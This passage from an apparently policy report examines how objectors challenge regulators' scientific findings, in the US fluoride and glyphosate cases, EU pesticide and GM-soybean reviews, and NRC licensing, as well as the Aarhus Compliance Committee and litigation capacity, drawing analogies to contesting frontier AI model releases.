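His conclusion is more open to dispute than these numbers make it seem. The studies show an association, which is all that EPA's method requires at the hazard stage, but something other than fluoride might explain part of it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen did not rely on a larger analysis, summarised in the programme's published report, that found a loss of 1.63 points per milligram of fluoride in urine, or one point for about every 0.61 milligrams. That effect is roughly half as strong as the one in the analysis he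 used. With this weaker effect, the US median would still be above the hazard level, but by much less.

The American Dental Association (ADA, 2025) objected strongly in a letter urging an appeal, warning that EPA might have to regulate other substances because of "a judicial misunderstanding and misapplication of science". The association also criticised the toxicology report for relying on 19 studies with unusual exposure levels and samples that were too small.

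### The appeal

The Biden administration's EPA appealed in January 2025. The Trump administration continued the appeal, although its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a long-standing critic of fluoridation. EPA did not ask the appeals court to review Chen's scientific findings. Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling* reports that EPA preferred "more straightforward legal grounds" and accused Chen of turning section 21 into "a license for judicial rulemaking". The petitioners' lawyer, Michael Connett, told E&E News, in *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*, that the finding of unreasonable risk had therefore gone unchallenged. But EPA's choice is weak evidence that Chen was right, because appeals judges seldom overturn findings of fact and a legal argument had a better chance.

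On 21 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Chen's decision. US judges are supposed to decide cases on the evidence the parties choose to present. Both sides had agreed not to use the toxicology review at the first trial, and both later told Chen he could rule on the evidence from that trial alone, but he insisted on seeing the review. The appeals judges held that he had taken over the case, and ordered the district court to decide it again using only the first trial's record. Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reproduces the ruling.

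The appeals judges let the petitioners keep evidence from the first trial that had not been in the 2016 petition, but only because EPA had also introduced new evidence. They did not decide whether petitioners can normally add evidence in court, or whether fluoridated water is safe. The district court must reconsider these petitioners' standing.

In August 2026, the Supreme Court gave the petitioners until 18 October to seek its review, according to its docket for *Food & Water Watch, et al., Applicants v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). They are not known to have done so. Their petition to EPA is now ten years old, and no court order requires the agency to act on it. In December 2025, while the appeal was pending, the petitioners asked a judge to award them $9.5 million in legal fees, Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency* reports, but they have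 since lost the judgment on which that request depended. EPA has begun its own assessment of fluoride's toxicity, which could lead it to change the federal limit on fluoride in drinking water, according to Dentaltown's *ADA Urges Deliberate EPA Fluoride Review After Ninth Circuit Ruling* (2026).

The new decision on fluoride will have to rest on what experts told the court in June 2020. Such a rule would hurt an AI developer's critics more, because six-year-old test results would describe models no longer in use.

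Another section 21 dispute concerns a danger more like those frontier developers test for. Three environmental groups want EPA to act on hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical that some oil refineries use. They fear a rare accident that releases a cloud of it, not everyday exposure. EPA's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) shows that in May the agency was trying to end the case before trial.

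### The cancer finding on glyphosate

Courts review most US challenges to an agency's science much less closely than they do under section 21. In early 2020, EPA concluded in a periodic review that glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was "not likely" to cause cancer in people. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups, including farmworker groups, challenged this finding in the Ninth Circuit. Under US pesticide law, the judges had to uphold it if "substantial evidence" supported it. Despite its name, this standard is fairly easy for an agency to meet. It requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it.

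In June 2022, the judges unanimously held that EPA had failed to meet that standard. The agency had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause any cancer, even though it had said it could not tell whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. EPA had also departed from its own guidelines on animal studies. Under those guidelines, a significant result on either of two statistical tests is enough. One tests whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, and the other tests whether dosed animals have more tumours than undosed ones. EPA had discounted some tumours because they were significant on only one test.

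The court set aside EPA's conclusion on human health and sent the matter back to the agency. It did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, and the groups did not have to prove that it does. EPA withdrew the whole decision that September, but glyphosate stayed on sale.

Such challenges became more important after a 2026 Supreme Court ruling. The Court held that federal law bars claims that Roundup's maker failed to warn its users, as Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports. People who distrust the label now have fewer ways to bypass EPA's assessment.

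Objectors can also win by pointing to something an agency left out. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on a flame retardant because the agency had not properly addressed exposure through waste, wastewater and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*.

Companies use the same kind of review against findings of danger. EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride banned 40 of the industrial solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, and the Sierra Club also challenged it. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi sided with industry and struck down both the rule and the risk determination behind it (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*).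 If an AI regulator declared a model too dangerous to release, the developer would probably have more money than any critic to spend on such a case.

### TestBioTech and the modified soybean

In June 2012, the European Commission allowed companies to import a Monsanto soybean for food and animal feed. The plant makes its own insecticide and survives spraying with glyphosate. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had advised that it was as safe as ordinary soybeans. TestBioTech, a German group that scrutinises genetic engineering, and two allied organisations disagreed. They used internal review, a procedure that lets environmental groups ask the Commission to reconsider its own decision (the EU has since widened it). They argued that EFSA had not properly shown the soybean to be equivalent to ordinary ones, and had neglected possible immune reactions and the combined effects of the plant's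 insecticide and other substances.

In January 2013, the Commission refused to change its decision. TestBioTech lost in the EU's General Court in 2016 and again in the Court of Justice in 2019, seven years after its request.

An objector must present facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the Commission's decision, but does not formally have to prove that the product is dangerous. If the Commission rejects the objection, the objector can go to court. The judges check whether the Commission followed the rules, considered the relevant evidence and avoided a "manifest error", but they do not reassess the science themselves. To establish a manifest error, the objector's evidence must make the official assessment implausible.

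TestBioTech had mostly identified gaps, such as tests that it thought EFSA should have required. The General Court held that these gaps were not enough without substantial evidence that they cast serious doubt on the soybean's safety. An outside group can seldom supply that evidence, because it would come from the missing tests. TestBioTech also could not strengthen its case later, since the judges would consider only grounds and evidence from its original request, which it had six weeks to prepare.

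Pesticide cases have followed a similar pattern. In February 2024, the General Court rejected a challenge by Pesticide Action Network Europe to the renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. EFSA had identified serious risks to bees and aquatic life, but the court accepted that the Commission could deal with them by restricting how farmers use the product. The network appealed. A year after that ruling, environmental groups won three cases over glyphosate and two fungicides, boscalid and dimoxystrobin. The Commission had extended all three approvals while safety reviews were overdue. The General Court held that the Commission could not do this automatically and had to check whether the manufacturers were to blame for the delay. The groups won because the Commission had misread the law, so the judges did not have to decide whether the pesticides were safe.

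### Objections to nuclear licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hears scientific objections before it grants a licence, but it admits few of them. Objectors normally have 60 days after the official notice to request a hearing. They must have standing and submit at least one "contention", a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. For each contention, they must identify the disputed passage, supply facts or an expert's opinion, and show that the point could affect the licensing decision. For example, the NRC would reject a contention that only said the reactor was unsafe, but it might admit one saying that the flood analysis on page 212 leaves out the 2011 flood, which would have covered the backup generators.

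The NRC introduced this threshold in 1989 because vague objections had led to long hearings, and it calls the threshold "strict by design". Objectors have to do most of their research before they can demand documents from the company. In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and streamline its hearings, so outsiders may get even less time.

A contention that survives goes to a licensing board, which usually consists of a lawyer and two technical experts. In 2007, New York State objected to renewing the licences for Indian Point, a nuclear plant near New York City, arguing that the official analysis understated the cost of cleaning up after a severe accident. The board disagreed, but in 2016 the NRC's commissioners found that their staff had not justified some of the figures and ordered more analysis. Getting that order took New York more than eight years, even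 with a government's budget for experts and lawyers.

### How far courts defer

| Standard | What an objector must show | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgement | The risk is more likely than not unreasonable | Fluoride | Objectors won in 2024 and lost the judgment on appeal over procedure |
| Substantial evidence | No reasonable person could find the agency's evidence adequate | Glyphosate | Objectors won, and EPA withdrew its decision |
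| Manifest error | The official assessment is implausible | Modified soybean | Objectors lost |

Suppose a regulator had agreed with Heron's developer that completing one extra laboratory stage in ten is not "meaningful help". Under fresh judgement, the biologist would have to persuade a judge that the help probably is meaningful. Under the substantial evidence standard, she would lose if a reasonable expert could agree with the regulator, unless she found a contradiction like EPA's on lymphoma. Under the manifest error standard, she would almost certainly lose, because an experiment with 20 people in each group makes both conclusions plausible.

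For 40 years, US judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency can no longer count on a court to accept its definition of a term like "unreasonable risk", unless Congress left the definition to the agency. But *Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's findings of fact, such as the dose at which fluoride lowers IQ.

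*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened courts' deference to agencies on factual and predictive questions under NEPA, the law that requires environmental studies of major federal projects. After a study of more than 3,600 pages, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court faulted the study for neglecting the effects of additional drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court without dissent, holding that judges should give agencies substantial deference on a study's scope and detail.

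The Court had taken a similar view of forecasts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, where it said that judges should generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of what an AI model might help people do would easily fit that description. But these decisions concern public agencies carrying out tasks Congress gave them, and they give a court no reason to defer in the same way to a company's judgement of its own product.

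### Should judges settle scientific disputes?

Critics of the fluoride ruling argue that judges lack scientific training and hear mainly from experts each side picked. A single judge can also unsettle a national policy that another judge, given the same evidence, might have left alone. The substantial evidence and manifest error standards limit this danger by leaving close scientific questions to the agency.

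Chen's ruling supports only part of this criticism. He heard evidence for 17 days, used EPA's own method, and relied mainly on a federal scientific body's account of the research. He reached the same answer when he calculated the margin with a figure that favoured EPA. Much of his work was applying a known rule to numbers, which judges routinely do. EPA had rejected the original petition in under three months, and under a deferential standard it might never have had to defend its reasoning at a trial.

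The criticism is stronger where Chen went beyond the toxicology programme. The programme would not say whether 0.7 milligrams affects IQ, but Chen still found that dose too risky because it fell short of the required margin. His calculation with the 4-milligram figure depends entirely on that margin, since 0.7 milligrams would have been acceptable if the required margin were 5 instead of 10. The margin is a policy about how cautious to be, and no experiment can show that 10 is correct. But EPA had chosen it long before the lawsuit, so Chen did not have to make it up.

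The Ninth Circuit faulted him for waiting for a better review of the evidence, which scientists would consider sensible. A court protects the parties by deciding based on what they present, but this makes it a poor place to resolve a question on which the research is still changing. A board with technical members, like the NRC's, could understand new studies more easily, although the NRC's entry rules keep most objectors from reaching one.

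For AI, the lack of an agreed safety margin may be a bigger obstacle than judges' lack of training. Nobody has settled how far below a danger threshold a model's abilities must be, or how many dangerous requests a filter may let through. A judge who reviewed Heron's release afresh would have to set these limits before deciding whether the developer had met them.

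## How does the Aarhus Compliance Committee work, and do governments obey it?

Objectors can't win on the science if a country's rules keep them out of court. The Aarhus Convention, in force since 2001, limits such rules. Its parties are the EU and 47 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. Its Compliance Committee hears complaints from the public that a party has broken the convention. Governments often follow the Committee's recommendations only in part, and usually after years of delay. A dispute that began in 2008 eventually led the EU to change its law. The United Kingdom capped the cost of losing an environmental lawsuit partly because of another dispute that began that year, but it has never fully satisfied the Committee.

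### What Article 9 requires

The convention guarantees access to justice, as well as rights to information and participation. Article 9 sets out what national courts or similar bodies must offer.

| Provision | What a country must provide |
|---|---|
| Article 9(1) | A review for anyone whose request for environmental information an authority refuses or ignores |
| Article 9(2) | A review of whether a decision on a specific project, such as a nuclear plant, was lawful in substance and procedure |
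| Article 9(3) | A way to challenge officials or private parties, including companies, that break national environmental law |
| Article 9(4) | Effective remedies, including court orders where appropriate, through procedures that are fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive |
| Article 9(5) | Consideration of financial help and other ways to remove barriers |

Article 9(3) causes many of the disputes because it lets each country set criteria for who may sue. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, a study of how EU law has responded to the convention, the Committee does not expect countries to let everyone challenge everything, but their criteria must not be so strict that they "effectively bar all or almost all environmental organizations". The Committee looks at whether a country's rules leave environmental groups a realistic way into court, unlike a US federal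 court, which asks whether a particular plaintiff has suffered an injury.

Although Article 9(3) covers breaches by companies, only governments and the EU answer to the Committee. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) explains that a country is responsible for all its public bodies, including local councils and courts. The Committee examines whether people had a fair chance to influence or challenge a decision, and does not judge the safety of the project. In 2020, for example, Spain extended the operation of two reactors at the Almaraz nuclear plant until 2027 and 2028. The Committee found that Spain had broken the convention by not first giving people in Spain and Portugal a proper opportunity to take part. It did not decide whether the reactors were safe, and a similar committee for AI would not decide whether Heron was safe.

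### From complaint to findings

Suppose Alder Plating were in a country that had joined the convention, and the courts there let only people living within 500 metres of the plant challenge its permit. A river group based five kilometres downstream would have to try the national courts before complaining to the Committee. The Committee considers whether complainants used domestic remedies, but makes an exception if those remedies would have been inadequate or unreasonably slow.

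The group could then write to the Committee, as any person or organisation can. The governments elect its nine members, who are independent legal experts and serve without pay. They can reject a complaint that is anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and can deal more briefly with one that raises a legal question they have already settled. About 35 per cent of the public's complaints have been inadmissible or ended without findings, according to Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* (2026), a blog by barristers, some of whom have represented the UK before the Committee.

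If the complaint is admissible, the government replies in writing and the Committee usually holds a hearing with both sides. The group would need evidence of how the country's courts behave in practice, because the Committee held in a complaint about Germany that the mere possibility of judges interpreting a law too strictly was not enough. The Committee sends draft findings to both sides for comment before it adopts the final version, which neither side can appeal.

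If the river group won, the Committee would recommend that the country change its 500-metre rule. It could not cancel Alder's permit, reopen the court case or award the group any money. Later objectors might benefit from the new rule, but the group itself might get only a finding that it was right.

### Endorsement, follow-up and sanctions

The Committee submits its findings for endorsement to the Meeting of the Parties, which the governments now hold every four years. If the government concerned agrees, the Committee can make recommendations to it without waiting for the meeting. The parties normally decide by consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a three-quarters majority of those voting. When all 48 parties are present, 13 votes are enough to block a decision, and the EU alone has 27.

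Lawyers disagree about whether endorsement makes a finding legally binding. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) treats an endorsed finding as an official interpretation of the convention that binds all the parties. Schneider and Andrusevych call this binding character "undisputed". But *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* concludes that findings may not be strictly binding even after endorsement, because the parties created the Committee as a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" body.

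After endorsement, the government must submit a plan of action and then report on its progress. The Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* reproduces the draft decisions for the 2025 meeting, under which governments would submit plans by July 2026 and progress reports in October 2027 and October 2028. The Committee assesses the reports and tells the next Meeting of the Parties whether the government has done enough.

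The parties can issue a formal caution to a government that refuses to comply, and can later suspend its rights and privileges under the convention. In 2012, the Committee found that people in Bulgaria could not challenge land-use plans or permits to build and operate certain projects. Bulgaria replied that it did not need to change this because people could challenge the environmental assessments behind those plans and permits. The parties cautioned Bulgaria in 2017, and it still had not complied eight years later. The draft decision for 2025 would keep that caution and add a second one in January 2028 unless Bulgaria first fixes other failings in how it consults the public on land-use plans. A government willing to accept public criticism can therefore avoid stronger penalties for many years.

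### How often do governments comply?

*Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful* (Samvel 2020) examined what governments did after the Committee's rulings on Article 9 from 2004 to 2012. It compared the recommendations in each case with the progress that the Meeting of the Parties later recorded. Governments had complied at least partly in fewer than 41 per cent of cases and had made no progress in 59 per cent. The cases involved only twelve parties, so a few different outcomes would have changed these percentages noticeably.

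The 41 per cent includes governments that had only partly complied. It also measures changes in law better than changes in what courts do. When Germany amended its law, for example, the Committee accepted the amendment without asking for evidence that judges were applying it. But the count was made in 2020, so it leaves out later reforms, such as the EU's in 2021. Article 9 may also be unusually hard to comply with, since a government may find it easier to publish a document or hold a consultation than to change who can sue it.

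Samvel argues that governments comply when a recommendation suits their domestic circumstances, and that the legal status of the Committee's rulings matters much less. Compliance differed between countries even though all the rulings had the same status, which supports this view. Germany had to remove one restriction on the legal arguments that environmental groups could use in court, and Samvel counts only 36 months of non-compliance there. Spain had to extend legal aid to small environmental groups, which required help from its justice ministry. Eight years after the Committee's finding, Spain's environment ministry could report only that the two ministries had met. But Samvel's explanation is hard to test, because anyone can decide afterwards that a recommendation didn't suit a government that ignored it.

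Bechtel (2019), a lawyer at the environmental law group ClientEarth, gives a bleaker account. In early 2019, the Committee reviewed the progress that the EU, the UK, Armenia, Austria, Bulgaria, Romania and Spain had made since the 2017 meeting. None had fixed its failures on access to justice, though some had tried. Austria had let environmental groups bring more cases about waste, water and air pollution, but not about other environmental laws. Armenia had passed a new law that let groups sue only if they had taken part in the original decision, and the Committee rejected that condition.

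The review came less than a year and a half after the 2017 meeting, which is a short time for a country to change its court rules. It also covered only governments that had already failed to comply, so it is weak evidence of how governments usually respond. ClientEarth had itself brought complaints against the EU and the UK, which gave it a reason to emphasise their failures. In *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, Bechtel called the Committee arguably the most effective compliance mechanism of its kind.

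In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025), who chaired the Committee, argues that it has promoted compliance through careful, fair reviews and continuing dialogue with governments, and that its endorsed findings have significant legal effect on how people interpret the convention. His main worry is that the Committee takes too long, but he concludes that it is "not as weak as I anticipated in 1998".

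As a former chair, Ebbesson has an interest in the Committee's reputation, but his view is compatible with Samvel's figures, because a finding can influence judges in many countries even if the government it criticises does nothing. National courts have relied on the Committee's findings. The EU's Court of Justice has also made national courts more open to environmental groups. In 2022, it drew on Article 9(3) and the EU's own right to an effective remedy in holding that German courts must let such a group challenge the official approval of cars that might contain devices for cheating emissions controls. This is better evidence of the convention's influence than of the Committee's, because the court has avoided citing the Committee's findings on Article 9(3).

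### The complaint against the European Union

On 1 December 2008, ClientEarth complained to the Committee that people had almost no way to challenge EU institutions that broke environmental law. To sue in the EU's own courts, they usually had to show that a measure concerned them individually. The test was whether they belonged to a closed group whose members were already identifiable when the institution adopted the measure. Pollution can affect almost anyone, so there is seldom a closed group. As of 2021, nobody had ever met the test in a case brought to enforce EU environmental law in the public interest, according to *Access to justice on EU level* (Bechtel, 2021).

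The alternative was internal review, the procedure that TestBioTech used against the modified soybean. It covered only measures of "individual scope", such as permission for one company to sell one product. Groups could not use it to challenge the EU-wide extension of glyphosate's approval, because that was a general measure. Of the requests it received up to the end of 2020, the European Commission found about 80 per cent wholly or partly inadmissible.

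In April 2011, the Committee held off finding a breach because a relevant case was still before the EU's courts. But it warned that the EU would be in breach if the courts continued as before and the EU did not offer an adequate alternative. In 2012, the General Court ruled that limiting internal review to individual measures was incompatible with the convention. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in January 2015 because it considered Article 9(3) too imprecise for anyone to rely on directly. ClientEarth asked the Committee to resume the case, and on 17 March 2017 the Committee found that the EU had broken Article 9(3) and (4).

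Until the September 2017 meeting, the parties had endorsed all of the Committee's findings by consensus, which included the government at fault. At that meeting, the EU proposed that the parties only "take note" of the findings against it, arguing that its political institutions could not tell its courts how to interpret the law. This was a reasonable objection to the recommendations about the courts, but it did not explain why the EU couldn't widen internal review through legislation. Georgia, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and others resisted the proposal, and the parties postponed the decision until 2021.

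The European Commission proposed a new law in October 2020 and asked the Committee for advice on it. The Committee objected to an exemption for measures that required further implementing rules, and EU legislators removed it. The law took effect in October 2021, almost 13 years after ClientEarth complained, and the parties endorsed the 2017 findings the same month.

Environmental groups can now request internal review of general measures, and of measures in other policy areas that break environmental law. Since April 2023, other members of the public have also been able to request review, through a lawyer or an environmental group. They must show that the measure directly affects their rights, or gather support from at least 4,000 people in five member states, including 250 from each. By mid-2025, none of them had made a request.

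The Council of the European Union thought the reform had addressed all of the Committee's concerns. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* disagrees, partly because the conditions for individuals are still strict and the procedure still excludes non-binding guidance. But environmental groups have used the new law. The Commission received 48 requests in the 14 years before the reform (about three a year) and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025 (about 19 a year). It now rejects more of them on their merits instead of refusing to consider them. Before the reform, no request had led the Commission to revise or withdraw a measure, and this may not change much because the same institution still reviews its own decision.

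The 2021 law left out decisions on state aid, or government financial support for businesses. In 2015, two Austrian groups, Ökobüro and Global 2000, had complained that they could not challenge the Commission's approval of UK support for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. The Committee agreed with them in March 2021. That October, the EU persuaded the other parties to postpone endorsement again, and it had planned to vote against the findings if they refused, according to EU Monitor.

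The Commission changed its state aid rules on 12 May 2025. Environmental groups can now ask it to review some final decisions to allow state aid, if they identify the EU environmental law that the aid breaks. The Committee concluded in a draft report that the change fulfilled its recommendations. The parties endorsed the findings in November 2025, about ten years after the complaint.

The EU's reforms are strong evidence that the Committee can change the law. The Court of Justice had refused to widen internal review, and legislators then widened it in direct response to the Committee. But both times, the EU delayed endorsement until it had a remedy that suited it, and it did not change the courts' test of individual concern. This also fits Samvel's argument about domestic circumstances.

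### The complaints about UK legal costs

In the UK, the loser of a lawsuit normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. An environmental group that challenges a government decision and loses could owe far more than it can afford, so it may not sue even if it has a good case. Environmental groups that sue under US citizen suit laws rarely face this risk.

ClientEarth, the Marine Conservation Society and the campaigner Robert Latimer complained to the Committee about this in 2008. In 2010, the Committee found that the UK had not made sure that environmental cases were affordable, and it has repeated the criticism in later cases. One involved Greenpeace, which lost an application for judicial review (a court's check on whether an official decision was lawful) in December 2011. A court ordered it to pay £11,813 and later reduced this to £8,000. IEMA's *Legal brief Aarhus committee rules on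 NGO costs* reports that the Committee found even the lower sum made the procedure prohibitively expensive.

In 2013, England and Wales capped how much the losing side pays towards the winner's legal costs in many environmental cases. An individual who loses pays the public authority no more than £5,000, and an organisation no more than £10,000. If the claimant wins, the authority pays no more than £35,000. Suppose a conservation group spends £60,000 on its own lawyers. If it loses, the case costs it up to £70,000. If it wins, it can recover at most £35,000, which leaves it at least £25,000 worse off.

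The Committee deserves only part of the credit for the caps, because the European Commission was also suing the UK over legal costs in the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against the UK in February 2014. The UK has since left the EU, so the Committee now has to persuade its government without that court's help.

In February 2017, the UK government changed the rules in England and Wales so that judges could adjust a cap during a case. According to ClientEarth's *New UN report criticises UK environmental justice* (2017), claimants could no longer know at the start how much they might have to pay. Friends of the Earth's *UN committee tells UK government to reverse court changes* reports that the Committee concluded the change had moved the UK further from compliance. When the UK then sent a progress report made up largely of text from earlier ones, the Committee expressed its "disappointment".

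The main unresolved problem is that the caps don't cover every type of environmental case. For example, they exclude private nuisance claims, in which people sue a neighbour, such as a factory, whose smoke or noise spoils their use of their home. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, traces this dispute to complaints from 2013 and notes that the parties recorded the UK's non-compliance in both 2017 and 2021. The draft decision for 2025 acknowledged some progress in all parts of the UK. It also called for better financial help for claimants, and for courts to consider how far a case had gone when ordering the loser to pay. The second change would help groups in Greenpeace's position, whose cases end early.

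### The November 2025 meeting

The UK refused to accept the draft decision at the Geneva meeting in November 2025, mainly because of a newer finding. Friends of the Earth had complained in 2017 that the government did not properly consult the public on the EU withdrawal bill, which affected environmental law. The Committee upheld the complaint on 3 October 2025. In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Aarhus Convention* (2025), the government said it would "strongly disagree" with the Committee's interpretation. Day reports in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that, on the morning of the meeting, the government announced it would not endorse the findings on legal costs either.

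The UK first proposed postponing all the findings, against every government, until the next regular meeting in 2029. The EU and its member states wanted to postpone only the most recent ones, to a special meeting in 2026, because they had not had time to study them. This was a fair complaint, since the bill finding had come out only six weeks before the meeting, but Barritt and Leino-Sandberg point out that the parties had followed the same timetable at six earlier meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a Committee member and former adviser to the Court of Justice, told governments that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them".

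In the end, the parties postponed only the decision on the UK, according to the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations in the decisions about other countries. This suggests the UK expects endorsed findings to have some legal effect, as Ebbesson argues, since otherwise it would have had less reason to object.

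In April 2026, the Committee asked the UK for a plan of action on the draft decision. The UK declined, saying the parties had not endorsed the draft, Landmark Chambers reports. That reason is stronger for the new finding about the bill than for legal costs, on which the parties had already endorsed earlier findings. The Environmental Law Foundation warns in *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* that the refusal could delay any action on costs until after the 2029 meeting.

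Governments also clashed over who should sit on the Committee. The European Commission nominated one of its own lawyers, although by custom serving government officials had not been members. Langrand (2025) reports in *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* that the Committee's chair threatened to resign if the lawyer won, and that the Commission accepted a compromise candidate.

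The parties are now reviewing how the compliance procedure works. At a June 2026 meeting, the EU and its member states supported a UK suggestion that the review could reopen the 2002 decision that set up the Committee, according to the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The EU says it wants an independent and effective Committee, but the governments that the Committee judges will write any new rules.

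## How many challenges can groups, agencies and courts handle?

A right to challenge a decision achieves little if nobody can afford to use it or if the ruling comes too late. In the United States, a few organisations bring a large share of the suits against polluters, and these organisations are often not located where enforcement is weakest. The Aarhus Compliance Committee usually takes more than four years to reach findings, and contested lawsuits can take as long. A frontier developer could release several newer models in the time it takes to get a ruling on a challenge to the first.

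### A few groups in a few states

*Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) examines US environmental cases from 2001 to 2016 and estimates that citizens filed about 80 suits a year against polluters under the main air, water and waste laws, while federal officials issued about 2,500 enforcement orders a year. Gardner's data suggest a higher number of citizen suits, about 110 a year under the Clean Water Act alone, but that is still less than a twentieth of the number of federal orders.

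California and Washington accounted for 40 per cent of the suits against polluters in the researchers' sample. The California Sportfishing Protection Alliance filed 43 of California's 109 suits, and Waste Action Project and Puget Soundkeeper Alliance together filed 33 of Washington's 43. These three groups brought half of the sampled suits in the two busiest states, and private enforcement there could fall sharply if one of them lost its funding.

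Texas has about five times as many facilities with pollution permits as Washington. Yet Washington had 148 federal cases under the pollution laws in 16 years, counting every kind of plaintiff, and Texas had no more than 24. The number of environmental groups in a state strongly predicted its number of cases. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun calculate that a state in the top 15 per cent by number of groups would have about 49 pollution cases over the period, compared with 11 for the median state. The strictness of a state's own enforcement made no detectable difference to the number of cases.

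The researchers conclude that groups mostly sue where they and their members are based. The researchers also treat the number of groups as a sign of public support for environmental protection, so their data can't show whether places with weak enforcement lack lawyers and money or lack people who want to sue. They suggest the uneven spread of lawsuits could push polluting projects towards states where lawsuits are rare, but they did not measure whether companies moved.

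Technical knowledge matters more in AI disputes, and location should matter less because a critic anywhere can read a developer's published framework. So far, only a few small nonprofits have challenged frontier developers.

### What a case costs

Figures on the cost of a citizen suit are scarce and old. A 1984 Environmental Law Institute study, cited by Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, put the average at $40,000 (roughly $125,000 today) and the range at $4,000 to $200,000. Disputes about science can cost far more, as the fluoride petitioners' request for $9.5 million in legal fees suggests. Earthjustice, one of the largest environmental law groups, spent about $50 million a year on all its work when Adelman and Reilly-Diakun checked, while EPA spent at least $540 million a year on enforcement.

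Courts awarded environmental groups legal fees in 17 per cent of the cases they litigated. If a group spent $125,000 on every case and recovered all of it in 17 per cent of them, it would get back an average of about $21,000 per case and have to raise the other $104,000 from donors. But the fee data mostly cover suits against the federal government. Groups that sue polluters probably recover more, because polluters often pay legal fees as part of a settlement.

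### How a few suits can fill an agency's schedule

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the work they cause. Between 2005 and 2015, plaintiffs filed only about 13 suits a year over missed deadlines for protecting species, but together the suits concerned 1,441 species, or about ten per suit. Congress's audit office found that the Fish and Wildlife Service had to delay other duties to meet the deadlines it agreed to in settlements. By September 2016, the service had a backlog of nearly 600 overdue decisions on petitions and related tasks. An AI regulator could face the same problem if one complaint disputed the risk determinations for a developer's whole range of models.

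The EU's AI Office may struggle even without many complaints. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as "small" but gives no headcount. It was written in May, before the office gained its enforcement powers. It also cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since given the office more AI systems to supervise.

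Christoph compares the office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms. That team had more staff and years of experience in competition law. It opened cases against several platforms soon after the rules took effect, but none of the cases led to a fine in the first year.

Officials can move faster when they prioritize a case. California's attorney general sued OpenAI about two months after announcing his investigation. But ten months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, he had announced no conclusion about the alleged framework breach. A staff shortage could explain this, but so could doubts about the evidence or a decision to concentrate on the Hugging Face intrusion.

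Outside experts are also scarce. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's staff. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, ten full-time reviewers could complete about 30 such reviews a year. Testing the models as well would take longer.

Developers, auditors, regulators and critics all want these experts, and demand will grow as the White House agreement and the Illinois audit rule take effect. An expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer may be unable to help someone challenge that developer. Compulsory audits could therefore make it harder for outsiders to find experts at first, although steady demand should eventually attract more people to the work.

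### The Aarhus Committee's backlog

The Compliance Committee's unpaid members had only two full-time staff to assist them in March 2025, according to Bechtel. The Committee had adopted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public in just over 20 years, or between four and five a year.

Complaints arrive faster than that. The Committee numbers them in sequence, and one from 2022 is number 194, which implies about ten a year since 2004. About 35 per cent end without findings, which leaves six or seven a year that need them. The backlog would therefore grow even if the Committee spent no time on the others. The Committee has sometimes decided two complaints together, which narrows the gap slightly.

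Bechtel writes that the complaints the Committee was resolving in early 2025 mostly dated from 2015 to 2017. Some complaints move faster. The Committee adopted its findings on a 2020 complaint about Spain's Almaraz reactors on 12 March 2025, according to a Council of the European Union paper. The complaint about the UK's EU withdrawal bill took about eight years. While it was pending, barristers at Landmark Chambers warned that the bill would have been law for more than five years by the time the Committee ruled, which they said raised "serious issues" about whether the Committee could protect the public's rights. The findings came more than seven years after the bill became law.

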